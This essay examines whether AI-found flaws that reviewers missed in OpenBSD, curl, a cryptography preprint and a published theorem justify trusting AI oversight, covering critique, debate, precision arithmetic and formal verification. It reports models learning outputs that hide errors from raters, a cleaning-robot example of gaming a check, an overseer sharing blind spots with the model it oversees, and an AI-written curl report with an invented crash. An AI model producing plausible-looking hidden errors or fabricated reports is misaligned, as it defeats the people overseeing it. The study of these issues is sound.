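# AI-found flaws that humans missed as evidence for trusting AI oversight

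## What scalable oversight is and why caught flaws are offered as evidence for it

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Some people see discoveries like this as evidence about *scalable oversight*, methods meant to let people judge AI work correctly even when it is too hard or too plentiful for them to check alone. The OpenBSD code was written and reviewed by people, so the discovery applies to AI work only by analogy. If an AI system can find flaws in human code that competent reviewers missed, perhaps it can also find mistakes in AI work that human supervisors would miss.

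### Why people need help judging AI work

Developers shape a modern AI system largely by judging what it does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. People also judge an AI system's work when a programmer merges its code or a company decides that the system is safe to release. This works only as far as the judges can see the mistakes. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) described the danger that models may learn to give outputs that look good to people but contain errors that people systematically fail to notice. An output with a hidden error earns the same rating as a sound one, and probably a better rating than an honest admission of failure, so training can favour such outputs.

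People can fail to supervise an AI system well because they lack time or skill. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the lack of time with a robot that cleans an office. A person could judge the robot's work by inspecting the room for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. The developer therefore relies on a signal that is quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot can satisfy it by leaving dirt under the rug. More time helps little when the supervisor lacks skill, for example when they can't follow a proof the system has written. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires.

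Both causes are at work in software now. Maja Trębacz, who worked on automated code review at OpenAI, said in a talk that people's ability to verify code has to grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it (Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*). Developers already leave much of the judging to AI. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in the essay *An Alien Mind* that another AI system usually evaluates a model's actions during alignment training, by comparing them with a written specification or a learned model of preferences. How far people should trust these judgments is still an open question.

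### Critique as a remedy

A *critique* is a written claim, by an AI or a person, that a piece of work has a particular flaw, usually with a reason. Under the proposal, one AI system writes critiques of a piece of work and gives them to a human judge, who makes the decision. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) argued in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that this could work because verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one. A programmer who would never notice a missing check in ten thousand lines of code can often confirm it in minutes, given the line number and an input that crashes the program.

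Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) had already stated the more general assumption in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*: for many tasks, it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. They supported it with an analogy to the theory of computation, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) had drawn a few months earlier in *AI safety via debate*. Given a map of towns and roads, finding a round trip that visits every town exactly once can take exponentially long in the worst case with known methods, but anyone can check a proposed trip by tracing it on the map. Most computer scientists believe that, for a large class of problems, finding a solution is harder than checking one (the conjecture that P is not equal to NP).

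Critique takes the analogy one step further, to answers that the judge cannot check even when they are in plain view. Let *q* be the question, *x* an answer and *y* a critique of that answer, and let *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) be true when the judge, having read the critique, still finds the answer good. The system then has to solve

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

or, in words, to find an answer that survives every possible critique. The judge never has to search for flaws, and only evaluates one answer against one critique at a time. The formula also contains an asymmetry that matters for everything built on catches. A single valid critique proves that an answer is flawed, while an answer is sound only if *every* critique of it fails, and nobody can try them all.

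A critique may have flaws of its own that the judge cannot see. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed systems that point out flaws in the critiques, then flaws in those objections, and so on, until the exchange becomes a debate between two AI systems in front of a human judge. In theory, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is far larger than the class of problems whose answers the judge could check alone. Irving and colleagues presented this as an analogy and said that experiments must test whether it holds for human judges.

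The assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing it has known exceptions. Leike and colleagues noted that judging a "yes" to a yes-or-no question can take as much work as answering the question, but that checking becomes easier again once the judge can demand an explanation. Likewise, a reader told only that a proof is wrong still has nearly all the work to do, unless the critique identifies a specific error, such as "line 14 divides by zero when n = 1". *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a harder exception. It separates crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy ones, and singles out the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Its main example is deciding what a collection of safety tests implies about a system that nobody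 can safely test in the real situation. People may reject a correct critique of that kind of judgement or accept a wrong one.

In an appendix they labelled highly speculative, Saunders and colleagues considered a common security weakness that no human knows about. Human labels could not teach a model to detect it, because labellers would mark the weak code as safe. But a critic trained to raise points that people could verify might still bring it up, because a person could confirm the weakness once shown it. The OpenBSD catch looks much like this, except in how the ability arose. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account of the work, that nobody explicitly trained the model for its security skills, which came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

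### From catches to trust

The argument from caught flaws to AI oversight has four premises. Premises 3 and 4 are also conclusions, since each is supposed to follow from the premises above it.

1. AI systems find real flaws in work that experts had reviewed and passed.
2. People can confirm those flaws once an AI system has pointed them out.
3. So AI critique adds information that human review lacks.
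4. So people can rely on AI in overseeing work, including the work of other AI systems.

Case reports and large audits both bear on premise 1. Carlini and colleagues point out that this evidence has an advantage over ordinary benchmarks. A model can pass a test on known bugs by reproducing answers from its training data, which cannot include the answer for a bug that nobody had discovered.

Premise 2 depends on how people check findings they could not have produced, and the main measure of this is the share of reports that survive checking in the large audits. Confirming a flaw requires more than reaching the right verdict. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) observes that most experiments on scalable oversight have tested only whether the judge correctly accepts or rejects a solution. In such an experiment, a judge who rejects a flawed proof for the wrong reason counts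 as a success but may well fail on the next proof.

The direct evidence for premise 3 comes from experiments in which people judge work with and without AI critiques. A flaw that humans missed does not establish the premise on its own, because another week of human review might have found the same flaw. Critiques can also do harm. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), summarizing earlier work, notes that critics help people find flaws but sometimes hallucinate problems.

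Tests with planted errors, which researchers deliberately put into sound work, bear on premise 4. People who rely on an auditor act on what it doesn't flag as well as what it does, and only a test with known errors can show how much it misses. Theory is also relevant, as is evidence on *correlated errors*, the mistakes that two reviewers tend to make on the same items.

The step from premise 3 to premise 4 is by far the largest. An adviser can be useful without being safe to rely on, and the errors in AI work may not resemble the errors in old human code. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates an AI system's remaining mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. If the overseer shares training data or weights with the system it oversees, it may well miss the same mistakes. This is already a practical concern, because OpenAI's code reviewer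 and code generator are the same underlying model given different tasks.

### What a flag is worth

Arguments about these premises often contain mistakes about a few simple quantities. An *AI auditor* is an AI system that looks for flaws in a piece of work. A *flag* is a flaw it reports, before anyone has checked it. A flag becomes a *confirmed finding* when a named check (an expert, a running test or a formal proof) shows that the flaw is real, and a *false alarm* when checking shows that it isn't a flaw. *Precision* is the share of flags that are real flaws. *Recall* is the share of the real flaws that the auditor flags. The *base rate* is how common flaws are in the work before the audit.

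Suppose an auditor gives one verdict on each item, catches 80% of the flawed items and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. That sounds like a good auditor. How often its flags are right depends mostly on the base rate, as a count over 10,000 items makes plain:

| | 1% of items flawed | 30% of items flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed items | 100 | 3,000 |
| Flags on flawed items | 80 | 2,400 |
| Flags on sound items | 495 | 350 |
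| All flags | 575 | 2,750 |
| Precision | 14% | 87% |

In general, with recall *r*, base rate *b* and a share *f* of sound items wrongly flagged,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When flaws are rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real catches. Better recall hardly helps. At a base rate of 1%, if an auditor caught every flaw but also flagged one sound item in 20, only 17% of its flags would be correct. Reducing false alarms helps much more. For half its flags to be correct, the auditor with 80% recall would have to flag only about one sound item in 124, instead of one in 20. This is a large part of why software is such a favourable field for AI auditors. In the set-up that Carlini and colleagues describe, the model runs the program to check each suspected flaw before reporting it, which removes many false alarms.

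The arithmetic also means that precision does not carry over from one setting to another. The auditor in the example would have a precision of 94% on a test set in which half the items are flawed, but a much lower precision on carefully reviewed work.

Whether a flag is worth a person's time depends on costs too. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, the written account of OpenAI's code reviewer, want to show a flag to a programmer only when its expected value is positive:

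(chance it is right × cost saved) − cost of checking − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm).

If we leave out the last term for simplicity, catching a real flaw must be worth about seven times the effort of checking one flag at 14% precision, but only slightly more than that effort at 87%. Catching a remote crash in an operating system easily meets the higher requirement, while catching a misspelled comment does not.

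Precision and recall also trade off against each other, and the user can shift the balance through the prompt. A model asked for every possible issue finds more of the real flaws, but raises many more false alarms, than one asked for only the serious and certain ones. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall in the reviewer they released, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. For the automated checks used in training, they prefer to favor recall over precision. A precision figure reported without recall may therefore reflect little more than a cautious prompt.

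Human checks are also imperfect. Trębacz recalled that more than once she thought the reviewer's comments on her own code were wrong, and found only after an hour of digging that they were right. People who hurry through *triage*, which means sorting flags into real or false and serious or trivial, will dismiss some real flaws as false alarms.

### From early proposals to the audits of 2026

The 2016 paper on the cleaning robot treated oversight mainly as the problem of getting the most training out of a few careful human evaluations. In 2018 the emphasis moved to AI systems that help with the evaluation itself. One approach was debate, and another was *recursive reward modeling*, proposed by Leike and colleagues. In recursive reward modeling, people train a first system on a task they can judge, use it to help them judge a second system on a harder task, and repeat the process with still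 harder tasks. In one of their examples, an AI system writes research papers and another is trained to review whether the experiments were done correctly. They left open whether small errors at one level would grow into larger ones at the next.

Working critics came later, in 2022, when Saunders and colleagues trained language models to write critiques of summaries. The same year, Bowman and colleagues took up *sandwiching*, a way of testing oversight methods before broadly superhuman systems existed. Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than the participants but worse than experts, let the participants work with the model, and bring in the experts only at the end to mark the results. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues applied critique to computer code with CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained for the purpose.

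After that, AI review spread from experiments into ordinary work. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company, as well as every one inside it. In 2026, large audits used AI systems to search widely used software for flaws that nobody had planted and whose number nobody knew. Anthropic reported in April that its search had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Other audits examined published papers and proofs. Anthropic ran its search to secure software and measure what its model could do, not to test oversight, so it lacked the control groups and known answers that an experiment would have had.

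How far scalable oversight research has reached practice depends on what counts as scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. That may well be true of debate and the other elaborate schemes. But OpenAI's code reviewer is a counterexample if the term also covers an AI critic whose comments a human programmer can accept or reject.

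## Case reports of flaws that experts had missed

The best-known support for premise 1 comes from individual cases of a *human-missed flaw*, a real flaw in work that competent people had already reviewed and passed. The four cases here, two from software and two from mathematics, differ considerably in how closely people had checked the work before the AI did.

### A crash in OpenBSD

Computers exchanging data over the internet acknowledge what they receive, so that the sender knows what to send again. In 1998 the OpenBSD developers added an option called selective acknowledgement, which lets a machine report exactly which stretches of data have arrived. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the code for this option. According to *SN 1074 Notes*, a forum post, the developers reworked this code in 2019 to fix a different problem and left the flaw in place.

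Carlini and colleagues gave the model a copy of the software in an isolated environment and essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. Each run focused on a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. The successful run reported two defects that were harmless separately. The code checked only one end of a range in incoming messages, and it mishandled a situation that the programmers had every reason to think impossible. The missing check made that situation possible, and when it occurred, the operating system crashed. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash machines repeatedly over the network.

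The best confirmation came from OpenBSD (2026), whose developers issued a patch on 25 March and stated that invalid messages of this type could crash the system. *OpenBSD 7.9*, from the news site heise online, plays down the discovery, noting that the fix took three lines, that the developers had labelled it a reliability fix, and that users had it two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. Carlini and colleagues describe a way to crash a machine, which is less serious than a way to take control of it.

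The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The whole search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings, for an average of a few hundred dollars per finding. The $20,000 is the more useful figure for deciding whether to audit a system, though it leaves out the pay of the people who built the set-up and checked the reports.

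### A memory error in curl

curl is a program and software library for transferring data over the internet, and it runs on hundreds of operating systems. Its maintainers have worked on it for almost thirty years. They review proposed changes themselves and also run AI reviewers over them, as the project's lead explains in a passage quoted in flyingpenguin's *cURL Toe to Toe With Mythos*. Outsiders search the code too. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), on the blog daniel.haxx.se, that the project has received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, all of them prepared with some help from AI.

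On 15 September 2026 Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw in curl, now catalogued as CVE-2026-92392, that was found with OSS Scanner, the company's service for scanning important open-source software. After certain interrupted uploads, curl released a piece of memory but kept a reference to it and later used that memory as if it were still its own, an error called a *use-after-free*. In principle, a malicious server could use the flaw to run its own code on the user's machine.

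Tong's report came with a *reproducer*, a program or input that triggers the flaw so that others can observe it. curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours and rated it HIGH, the second-highest of their four levels and a rating they had used only twice since 2021. They shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six to release the fix on 14 October. They withheld the top rating because an attack would require so many conditions that a crash is the more likely result.

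The cost of the search is not public. Stenberg also does not say when the mistake entered the code, so reviewers may have overlooked it for many years or only for a few months. It is also unclear how much of the work Tong did and how much the scanner did. Stenberg writes only that the scanner presumably involves Anthropic's AI models.

### A broken step in a cryptography preprint

In December 2025 the cryptographers Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev posted a preprint called *SNARGs for NP from LWE*. A SNARG (succinct non-interactive argument) is a very short proof that a computation was correct. With one, a phone could send a heavy calculation to a cloud server and check the result without trusting the server or repeating the work. Cryptographers already know several ways to build SNARGs, but all have drawbacks. For example, some treat a hash function as if it were perfectly random, and others rest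 on assumptions that nobody can test. Guan and Yogev claimed a SNARG for every problem in NP (roughly, every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly) that relied only on the difficulty of a mathematical problem called *learning with errors* (LWE). Cryptographers have studied this problem for years and believe that even quantum computers cannot solve it efficiently.

Few people had had time to review the preprint. *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, a post on the security company zkSecurity's blog, reports that cryptographers celebrated the result and that Guan announced the error only a few days later.

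An experiment at Google revealed the error. Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* that they gave the preprint to an internal model and asked it to act as a hostile reviewer. In their experience, simply asking a model to check a proof often produces shallow or invented objections, so they had the model write a review, criticise that review for mistakes and hallucinations, revise it, and then repeat the criticism and revision once.

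The final review identified a mismatch between a definition and the construction that was supposed to satisfy it. Guan and Yogev's method compresses a long proof *π* into a short digest, its *shadow* *S*(*π*, *r*), using random choices *r*. Take two valid proofs *π* and *π*′ that look identical in the part the verifier reads. The definition required their shadows to be identical too, whatever the random choices:

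*S*(*π*, *r*) = *S*(*π*′, *r*) for every *r*.

The construction guaranteed only that the two shadows match for *most* choices of *r*. This would be a technicality in many proofs, but the security argument here assumed that committing to a proof tied the prover to exactly one shadow. A cheating prover who found one of the rare bad choices could escape that tie and produce an acceptable proof of a false statement.

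Woodruff and colleagues sent the critique to two other cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, who examined the paper independently and agreed that the gap was fatal to the main theorem. Guan and Yogev also accepted the critique, added a warning in red to the preprint, and later co-wrote the account of the episode in Google's paper. They have since recovered part of the result. After eight revisions, their paper, now titled *Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir* (Guan and Yogev, 2025), relies on a special kind of commitment scheme in addition to learning with errors, and so far they can build that scheme only from strong assumptions.

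Woodruff and colleagues did not report what the review cost. It also required work from Jain and Jin, who had to separate the fatal flaw from what they called noise, the less relevant issues that the model had also raised. zkSecurity noted that the account does not make clear whether the noise included false alarms. Outsiders cannot easily find out by repeating the experiment, because the model and part of the prompt are not public.

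### A gap in Theorem 17

The mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez (2026) reports in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* that AI found a flaw in his own work. He and his former doctoral student Ramón Ruiz-Medina had published an algebra paper in the journal *Semigroup Forum* in 2023. A subtle calculation in its last section had bothered Castillo-Ramirez for some time, and in 2026 he asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to check the paper.

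According to the model's reply, the proof of Theorem 17 was wrong because it misdescribed the kernels of certain functions, but the theorem still seemed to hold once the description was corrected. A function's kernel records which inputs the function sends to the same output.

Ruiz-Medina had pointed out the same problem a few months before. This makes the case an awkward example of a flaw that humans missed, because a person noticed the error before the AI did, even though the journal and both authors had let it through in 2023. Ruiz-Medina's earlier discovery is still valuable as confirmation. Castillo-Ramirez writes that the AI found the gap independently, and two readers finding the same gap separately is more convincing than an author agreeing with an objection after reading it.

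He focuses on how much of his own time checking takes, and gives no price for the query. He finds that he can verify a specific objection, such as a lemma that fails for *n* = 2, in a few minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

### What one catch can show

The OpenBSD patch is enough to show that AI systems can do more than repeat criticisms that human reviewers have already made. But one confirmed catch doesn't establish the auditor's precision or recall, or even how many pieces of work the auditor examined.

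The number of attempts matters more than it may seem. If each run has a chance *p* of finding a certain flaw, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* runs finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per run has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand runs. An impressive catch is therefore compatible with a very low success rate per attempt. This also applies to the OpenBSD runs, although they were not interchangeable, since each concentrated on a different file.

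This problem is milder than its counterpart in statistics, where a researcher who runs enough tests will get false discoveries by luck. The OpenBSD flaw is real no matter how many runs it took to find. But the hidden attempts affect the cost of finding a flaw and how far a user can count on the AI to find the next one. A supervisor who can afford to check a piece of AI work only once needs to know the chance of success in a single run, which can't be learned from a success story.

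### Selective reporting

Successes are also more likely than failures to be published. Woodruff and colleagues set out to present successful collaborations between researchers and AI, so they would have left out a preprint in which the model found nothing or only imaginary errors. The number of other papers they tried this way is unknown.

Bruce Schneier and David Lie made the same complaint about Anthropic in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), on the blog Schneier on Security. They wrote that the public had seen "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". Anthropic had reported that its outside experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Schneier and Lie found this figure impressive but incomplete, because it did not measure how often the model had flagged sound code before anyone filtered its output.

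Anthropic had a good reason for showing so little, because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched when Carlini and colleagues wrote their account, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. They instead published digital fingerprints of some undisclosed findings, so that outsiders can later verify that the findings existed then. This helps counter the suspicion that Anthropic invented its successes, but it doesn't show how many of the model's flags were false alarms. By November, Anthropic (2026) was publishing a running count, which stood at 5,087 disclosed vulnerabilities in 680 projects. That count covers reports that had already passed human review, whereas Schneier and Lie had asked about the output before review.

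curl's history shows how much the choice of example matters. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, recounts that an earlier Mythos scan of curl listed five "confirmed" problems, of which curl's team accepted just one as a vulnerability, and a minor one. (Fort works for AISLE, a security company that competes with Anthropic in this field.) Then came the serious flaw in September. In November the maintainers accepted only 5 of 45 vulnerabilities reported by OSS Scanner, though most of the rest were ordinary bugs. An enthusiast could tell the September story and a sceptic the other two, and neither would be saying anything false.

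### The dispute over the FreeBSD flaw

Critics disputed Carlini and colleagues' argument that a model cannot be recalling a bug that no one had discovered, and they did so over another of Anthropic's showcases. Mythos Preview had found a 17-year-old flaw, CVE-2026-4747, in the FreeBSD operating system's code for authenticating network requests, and had written a working attack.

*FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that the model merely retrieved the flaw from its training data, which contains a 2007 fix for it. FreeBSD's code and its counterpart in Kerberos, an authentication system developed at MIT, both descend from code written at the University of Michigan. MIT fixed the flaw in its copy in 2007, and FreeBSD imported the code a year later without the fix.

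Two public records, CVELogic's *CVE-2007-3999* (2007) and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-4747* (2026), describe the same kind of mistake in the same protocol. In both, a program puts incoming data into a space that may be too small for it. Carlini and colleagues' argument is too strong because, although the training data could not have contained a report of the FreeBSD flaw, it very likely contained a report of a closely related one.

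The blog has not shown that the model used that related flaw. The mistake is a textbook one, and the model may simply have noticed it while reading the code. An experiment could help separate the two explanations, for instance by repeating the search with a model trained on data without the Kerberos fix, but flyingpenguin doesn't report one.

Even retrieval would have some value for oversight. FreeBSD's developers could have read about the Kerberos fix at any time in those 17 years, but their code still lacked it. An auditor that recognises known mistakes wherever they reappear would catch some that people evidently miss. It would be much less useful against new kinds of mistakes, and that matters if AI systems make errors that human programmers rarely make.

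The blog and Anthropic also disagreed about which model had found the flaw. An earlier version of the flyingpenguin post suggested that it was an older Claude model. Nicholas Carlini wrote to the blog in April 2026 that he had used Mythos Preview. He said he had adapted a search set-up he wrote for Linux to examine FreeBSD and started it, and that the model then found the flaw and ranked it as the most severe. He added that Anthropic had meant to showcase the attack the model wrote more than the detection. The blog corrected the attribution but kept the charge of retrieval, which Carlini does not address in the replies the blog reports.

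### Whether anyone had looked closely

When AI finds a flaw in old software, we can often only guess whether a competent reviewer had studied the faulty code and missed it. One LessWrong commenter, discussing *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, was more surprised that human researchers had not found these flaws than that AI had. If nobody had read the code closely in years, the discovery mainly shows that AI can examine code that people don't have time to examine. That is weaker evidence that AI can help a supervisor who lacks skill than that it can help one who lacks time.

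Earlier scrutiny varied from case to case. The OpenBSD developers had worked on the relevant code in 2019, but they were focused on another problem. curl's code had been through human review, AI review and many outside reports, so its flaw is the best candidate for one that survived determined searching, provided the mistake was already there at the time. The cryptography preprint was only days old. One author knew of the gap in Theorem 17, but the journal's readers did not. Castillo-Ramirez writes that mathematicians often know of unrecorded errors.

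Carlini and colleagues give a stronger example from FFmpeg, a video-processing library. Security researchers test FFmpeg heavily by *fuzzing*, or feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Mythos Preview found a flaw there that 16 years of fuzzing and human review had missed. However, fuzzing is a poor substitute for careful reading, because random inputs may never produce the unusual combination that triggers a particular flaw.

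AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes tests in which the company's researchers isolated the code relevant to the showcased flaws and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw, and one small model worked out the core of the OpenBSD flaw. This suggests that the FreeBSD flaw, at least, was fairly easy to spot for anyone who looked in the right place.

Most of the difficulty in finding a flaw is knowing where to look, though. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that AISLE had told the models which code to examine and what sort of flaw to look for. Another commenter in the *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* discussion noted that the models caught the flaw in all 18 tests but also raised 12 of a possible 18 false alarms. If 1% of the code samples were flawed, only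 about 1.5% of the flags from an auditor with those rates would be correct.

AISLE responded with a new experiment, described in *System Over Model*, in which small models searched without hand-picked excerpts and repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw. An independent researcher, clearbluejar, then ran AISLE's program on about 50 files with two models that anyone can download, as described in *System Over Model, Tested*. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first. A second run found it, but the report was buried among many false alarms.

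## How people check a finding they could not have produced

When clearbluejar's second run found the FreeBSD flaw, someone still had to pick it out from the false alarms. Premise 2 is that people can do this even for flaws they would never have found themselves. Whether they can do so depends mostly on what the AI supplies with the flag. If it supplies a number to put into a formula, a person can check it in a minute, but an expert may spend days checking an argument in prose and still have doubts.

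### Counterexamples

A counterexample is a specific case in which a general claim fails. Suppose a paper contains the lemma that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every positive integer *n*. The formula goes back to Leonhard Euler, and a referee who tried a few values would find them encouraging. *n* = 1 gives 43, *n* = 2 gives 47 and *n* = 3 gives 53, all of them prime, and the pattern continues up to *n* = 39. An AI auditor then reports that the lemma fails at *n* = 40. The referee works it out:

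40² + 40 + 41 = 40 × 41 + 41 = 41 × 41 = 1,681.

Substituting the auditor's value, 40, gives a result that is divisible by 41 and therefore not prime, so the lemma is false. The referee doesn't need to know how the auditor found 40 or how often it wrongly flags errors elsewhere. This is the strongest check available because the referee doesn't have to trust the AI.

The referee must still check that the case meets the lemma's conditions. If the lemma covered only *n* below 40, the objection would be invalid. Someone must also decide how much the error matters. If the rest of the paper uses the formula only for small *n*, adding one condition fixes the error. But if a theorem needs the formula to give primes for every *n*, its proof no longer holds.

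Many real flaws have no counterexample, because the theorem is true and only the proof is wrong. To check such a flaw, a reader has to follow the argument. Some of the mistakes that AI pointed out to Castillo-Ramirez were shown by counterexamples to published theorems, but the gap in his own Theorem 17 was not.

### Reproducers

In software, the closest thing to a counterexample is a reproducer, which the AI supplies and a person runs. Running it may not reveal a memory error, because a program that reads memory it has already released may keep running normally. Testers therefore build the program with a detector such as AddressSanitizer, which tracks the memory the program may use and stops it at the first illegal access. For a use-after-free like the one in curl, the detector prints where the program released the memory and where it used it again.

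People have to run the reproducer themselves. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides for a talk, examines an AI-written report to curl that included a debugger session and the contents of the processor's registers at the time of the crash. The function named as the cause did not exist, the session was invented and the crash never happened.

When a reproducer, the test meant to trigger a flaw, doesn't crash the program, that shows much less than a crash would. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed*, a post about the company's AI auditing system, describes two serious Windows flaws that differ greatly in how easily they can be triggered. The first, in the service that sets up encrypted connections, takes two network packets and no special timing, though only on machines configured to accept such connections. The second, in the code that handles ordinary internet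 traffic, appears only if another part of Windows releases a piece of memory within a brief interval, so a correct reproducer could fail many times in a row. On a public benchmark, some of the system's sound reproducers failed only because they were in the wrong format for the testing tool.

A crash proves that there is a bug, but rerunning the reproducer doesn't show whether the bug threatens security. An attacker might be able to trigger it only after taking over the machine, or the reproducer might call an internal function in a way that no real program would. Stenberg finds AI tools great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding this context. The security company XBOW similarly complained that Claude Mythos Preview sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).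 Among flaws that the model had rated high or critical and that proved real, outside triage firms upheld the rating for about 69%, according to figures Anthropic published in May 2026.

### Machine-checked proofs

A formal proof can show that a program is free of a precisely stated kind of flaw, which no number of reproducers can do, because the proof covers every input. The prover writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in the language of a *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of the proof. If an AI writes all three parts, a person still has to read the definitions and the theorem, but can leave the proof to the kernel.

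This makes the length of a proof almost irrelevant. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long, and experts needed months to verify it. Claude wrote a formal version in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines and that six separate checkers accepted it. Both theorems have short statements that mathematicians have known for generations, so a person has relatively little to read.

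The same method now works on ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a joint project with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The project started from existing fuzz tests, each with an entry point that passes random inputs to the library. Anthropic turned each test's expected outcome into a theorem that, for *every* input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points in a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

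The guarantee is strong but narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists its conditions: a single-threaded program compiled for RISC-V processors, a fixed amount of memory, and a simplified model of how Linux behaves. The theorems don't cover code that the chosen entry points never reach. They also don't show that the output is right, so an image library could pass even if it turned every picture upside down.

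All of this assumes that the theorem means what people think it means. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give a small example of how that can fail, from a benchmark called FaithformBench. An AI system had to translate the deliberately wrong step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" into Lean. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. Its translation declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise is never true, and anything follows from a false premise. The wrong step had become a provable theorem, and the kernel would rightly accept the proof. A reader could discover the problem only by noticing the declaration of *x* and working out what it implied.

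Formal statements often differ from the mathematics they are meant to express. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent that wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean accepted 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Novaknown reports the same problem in finished work, where about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released with its AI-written mathematics papers, or 13%, did not state the theorem that the paper claimed.

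Proofs about software carry a second risk, because an AI system may describe the program wrongly before proving anything about it. When asked for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database, Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm Etcd is based on. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Anthropic's library proofs largely avoid this risk because they concern the compiled program itself, though people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux. As an easier safeguard for other projects, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the model and the real program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This catches some mismatches but can't prove that the two agree.

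Even when a proof has been formally verified, someone who knows the field still has to read the theorem's statement to check that it is the intended one. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes how Claude formalized a theorem from financial mathematics, a subject Traytel says he is clueless about. The work took three weeks and more than 100,000 lines of Isabelle. Traytel can be confident that the proof is valid, but the theorem's statement is complex, and he says he is in no position to discuss the mathematics. One of the original paper's authors would be a much better judge of whether Claude had proved the right thing. Formal proof therefore reduces what an unskilled supervisor has to check from a whole argument to one statement, but the supervisor must still judge that statement. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about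 the technology but says that hearing a system is formally verified does not fill him with confidence.

### Expert re-derivation

Often the AI can supply only an argument, such as "this step assumes something the definition doesn't guarantee". An expert then has to work through the step again, as Jain and Jin did with the cryptography preprint. The expert's agreement is good evidence that the AI is right, but it is less certain than the arithmetic at *n* = 40. It would be more careful to ask the expert whether the step holds before showing them the objection, because independent agreement is stronger evidence.

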